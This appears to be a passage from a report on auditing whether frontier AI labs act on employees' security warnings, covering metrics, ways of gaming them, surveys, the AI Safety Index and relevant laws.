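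The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a low number of public leaks among the signs of a good reporting culture. Leaks may be rare because a lab resolves problems internally, but also because its staff are frightened.

Real press reports have the same limitation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many of their colleagues disagree. According to AIWI, insiders now raise concerns anonymously through journalists far more often than under their own names. This makes even the stories hard to count, because two newspapers may be quoting the same person about the same warning.

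On-the-record interviews don't solve the problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussing the risks of AI. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic.

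Hindsight distorts the evidence further. After a breach, reporters and investigators look for someone who predicted it, and in a company that receives hundreds of warnings they will often find one. Suppose Lab B suffers two incidents, each after an ignored warning. People remember those two warnings and forget the other 98. If some of the 98 were mistaken or trivial, as they may have been, forgetting them makes the executives look worse than they were. Others may have described serious weaknesses that the executives were lucky nobody exploited.

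An auditor can avoid both errors by drawing a random sample of past warnings instead of starting from the incidents. Reviewers should judge each decision on what executives knew at the time, before learning what happened next.

### Five measures and how to game them

A lab with a proper register of warnings can calculate every measure below. Companies already record much of this information. The corporate data Stubben and Welch analysed included how thoroughly managers reviewed each report, how long they took and what they concluded. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems.

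| Measure | How a lab could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first answer | Send an automatic reply or a quick thank-you | Count only answers in which a person addresses the problem |
| Share of serious warnings that led to a change | Rate the difficult ones "medium", or count a new training slide as a change | Have an outsider re-rate a sample and test some of the repairs |
| Share of serious warnings closed by a signed risk acceptance | Sign them in bulk, or let a junior manager sign | Read them for reasons, expiry dates and the signer's rank |
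| Repeat warnings | Merge them into the old case, or discourage people from asking again | Search for reports by different people about the same system |
| What became of reporters after a year | Move them to dull work without calling it a demotion, or wait 13 months to dismiss them | Compare their pay, projects and departures with those of similar colleagues for two years |

The share of warnings that led to a change has no ideal value. If every serious warning produces a repair, staff may be reporting only problems that are easy to fix. A refusal can also show that executives listened, provided somebody gave reasons and signed it, so an auditor should look at changes and signed refusals together.

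Repeat warnings are ambiguous too. An employee who writes again thinks the first answer was inadequate, but a lack of repeat warnings may mean that employees have given up. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) recounts a case at ADT, a home security company. Over two years, its ethics hotline received more than seven calls that could have exposed a fraud early, but nobody followed them up properly. The fraud cost more than $100,000, and a manager there estimated that investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Searching the hotline's records for related calls could have revealed the pattern.

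The last measure is the hardest to manipulate and to interpret. One AI company insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A company might, for example, move the person who complained to another team and leave the person responsible in place, which a count of dismissals would miss.

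### One year of invented figures

A director receives the following figures from a lab's reporting channel. All of them are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings received | 200, of which the lab rated 40 serious |
| Median time to an answer from a person | Two working days |
| Serious warnings that led to a change | 12 (30%) |
| Serious warnings closed by a signed risk acceptance | 10 (25%) |
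| Serious warnings with neither, all over 90 days old | 18 (45%) |
| Repeat warnings | 14, of which 11 concern those 18 cases |
| People who gave a serious warning the year before | 40, of whom 10 have since left the company |
| Departures among similar staff | 12% |

Executives made a decision on only 22 of the 40 serious warnings. Most of the repeat warnings concern the other 18, so staff have noticed the lack of decisions. The response time of two working days is good, but a lab that wanted to look responsive would put that figure at the top of its report.

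The true share of serious warnings that received a decision may be lower than 55 per cent, because the lab may have underrated some warnings. Suppose the director asks someone from outside the lab to re-read 50 of the 160 warnings that the lab did not rate serious, and the reader thinks five of them were. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the lab underrated about 16 of the 160. That would bring the number of serious warnings from 40 to about 56, and if none of the extra 16 received a decision, the share that did would fall to 39 per cent. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to justify re-reading the other 110.

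Ten of the 40 staff who reported security concerns the previous year have left, about twice the normal rate. If they were no more likely to leave than anyone else, ten or more would leave only about 2 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove retaliation, because people who already plan to leave may feel freer to complain. The director should have someone independent interview the ten who left.

On these figures, the lab's leaders acknowledge serious warnings but don't reliably decide what to do about them. The director should ask who is responsible for each of the 18 cases and for a date for each decision. This judgement could change considerably if most of the 18 concern the same old storage system and engineers are due to replace it next month. In that case, the executives did make a decision and only failed to record it.

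### Testing the channel

An auditor can also send in a report and see what happens. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School did this with nearly 250 American companies for *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020). According to the 2018 version of the study, he drew a random sample of 250 from 685 companies in two stock indices of large and medium-sized firms. He then invented four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and had experienced compliance officers check that they were realistic.

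Over two months, Soltes sent the inquiries in random order through web forms, or by e-mail where a company had no form. Each asked what to do about something that might soon happen, so the company had a reason to reply. He checked for an answer after about two weeks and ignored automatic replies.

A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an e-mail address that rejected messages or a link to the wrong page. But more than 90 per cent answered in time. Soltes concluded that claims of companies routinely disregarding reports are overstated. He also found that the 13 per cent of companies that explicitly discouraged anonymity were more likely to have broken regulators' rules recently.

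The response rate is encouraging, but the results show little about whether companies act on the inquiries they receive. Soltes never followed up an inquiry, and most companies replied by asking for more information. His sample left out small companies, which are less likely to have a compliance department. He also did not ask about security. A lab needs an engineer to assess a weakness in a sandbox, whereas it can answer a question about bribery with a standard paragraph.

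A lab's directors could run a similar test. A trusted engineer sets up a harmless server with an obvious flaw, and someone reports it anonymously. The directors see how long the report takes to reach a person who understands it, whether anyone repairs the server, and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. At least one person outside the reporting channel must know about the test, in case the responders treat it as an attack. The directors should tell staff afterwards, and should not test often, because tests take time from the people who handle real reports.

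### Asking the staff

There is no reliable public figure for how many employees of any frontier lab know about its reporting channel and trust it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82 per cent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of blacklisting and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

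These answers fit the motives that former lab employees have described, but the 82 per cent figure is weak evidence about frontier labs. "AI workers" could include people at almost any software company, and the concerns included inaccurate products as well as safety, so someone who once chose not to mention a chatbot's mistakes in a meeting would count.

AIWI and Coventry University are running a better-designed survey, which asks staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for inconsistent responses. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it won't compare or rank the companies, so the results may help a regulator understand the industry without helping a director judge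 one lab. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to take part.

Experience in other industries suggests asking people who have used a reporting channel, not just those who know it exists. Insurance Journal (2024) described a survey by the consultancy EY of 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories. Of those who had used a reporting channel, 54 per cent said they had faced pressure not to use it. EY did not explain what kind of pressure.

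A lab can survey its staff on whether they can raise safety concerns without fear. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70 per cent agreeing that they can. But a lab could score 75 per cent overall while only a fifth of the team that matters most, the people who run its model tests, agree. An outside firm should collect the answers and report them by team, combining the smallest teams so that nobody can identify individuals.

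The survey should also ask whether employees noticed a security weakness in the past year, whether they reported it and whether anyone responded. Suppose all 3,000 employees at a lab complete the survey, and 270 say they reported a weakness. If the register contains only 200 warnings, up to 70 may be missing, perhaps because managers heard them in conversation and never wrote them down. Some colleagues may have reported the same problem together, so the lab would need to check before concluding that managers had hidden anything.

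### What the AI Safety Index measures

The latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, compares the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies. The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It gave no points where it had no information. The table shows the five frontier labs, with the previous summer's averages for comparison.

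| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, July 2025 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protection for reporting poor risk management or cybersecurity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Measures of whether the channel works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring for retaliation after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

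Four of the five labs protect employees who report weak security, at least on paper. None received points for measuring whether its reporting channel works, monitoring for retaliation for a year after a report, or having an outsider certify the system. The labs may do some of this privately, but a director can't infer from a good average score that anyone knows how the lab treats warnings.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, and some individual scores need careful reading. OpenAI scored 10 both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months, but its published deadlines apply to misconduct reports, not to safety concerns such as gaps in monitoring. It scored 0 for anonymous two-way messages, although its reporting line offers them. Meta's large rise may partly reflect fuller answers to the survey. The institute relied on older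 answers from xAI, which did not return the latest survey.

A company's policy can also be better than its behaviour. The institute considers Meta's scores reasonable but says the company undermines them by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Employees with a security warning may notice her case even though it has nothing to do with AI security.

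The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. An auditor can use the index's 29 points as a checklist for finding gaps in a policy, but the index does not measure how executives respond to warnings.

### Who could look inside

Illinois' SB 315 requires an annual audit, but an auditor could examine a model thoroughly without reading any messages from staff. The law also has rules on reporting, which the Future of Life Institute lists. Section 20 protects employees and requires an anonymous internal channel on much the same terms as California's SB 53, so an employee in Illinois has more to rely on than the state's general whistleblower law. The auditor should establish at the start whether the audit includes section 20. If it does, the auditor has a good reason to ask for the register and the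 monthly updates.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A channel for staff to report concerns is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so an auditor could reasonably ask to test it. But a lab that chooses and pays its auditor can agree on a narrower audit that leaves the channel out. Directors on the committee could prevent this by making the auditor's contract cover how the lab handles staff warnings.

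Embedded evaluators have the best chance of coming across warnings. METR's team at Anthropic works inside the company, so its members may read discussions of a weakness or hear about it from the people involved. OpenAI has also promised to let in outside monitors. But embedded evaluators won't necessarily see an e-mail from a researcher to an executive. METR's access also excludes legally privileged material, which could include the file on a warning if Anthropic's lawyers investigated it.

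How much evaluators can learn depends largely on whether staff will talk to them. The private interviews METR has proposed would help, but OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, METR's technical contact there, may discourage staff from speaking, whatever the company's reasons. Evaluators could ask each lab to promise in writing that employees may answer their questions, and to list the subjects employees may discuss.

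S. 5601, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, would require some of them to report to officials known or suspected thefts, sabotage and other material incidents affecting the security of their models. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about any information or incident that presents an acute national security risk. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill would cover companies with defence contracts for AI worth at least $100m in total if they have spent at least $1bn on AI research and development in three years, or if they use a model from a company that has.

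A warning that a foreign agency could copy the weights might count as such information, but the lab would decide whether the risk was acute. An executive who had already dismissed the warning would probably decide that it wasn't, so the Pentagon would see few warnings directly. The regular reports on access controls would still be useful, because an investigator could compare them with what staff had written at the time.

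The bill may also cover labs unevenly. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of a round of agreements in May 2026 because of a dispute over military use of its models, so the bill's coverage of Anthropic would depend on its other defence contracts or bids. S. 5601 will expire with this Congress if it doesn't pass. Lau and colleagues reported that the revised FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help to build new models. Incident reports come too late to show how a lab treats unconfirmed warnings.

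Any of these outsiders would need similar terms to judge whether leadership listens. They should be able to read the whole register, including closed cases, and choose which cases to examine. They should also interview staff who raised warnings without telling managers whom they chose, and send their findings to the board before executives can edit them. A lab's board can grant an auditor these terms without a new law.
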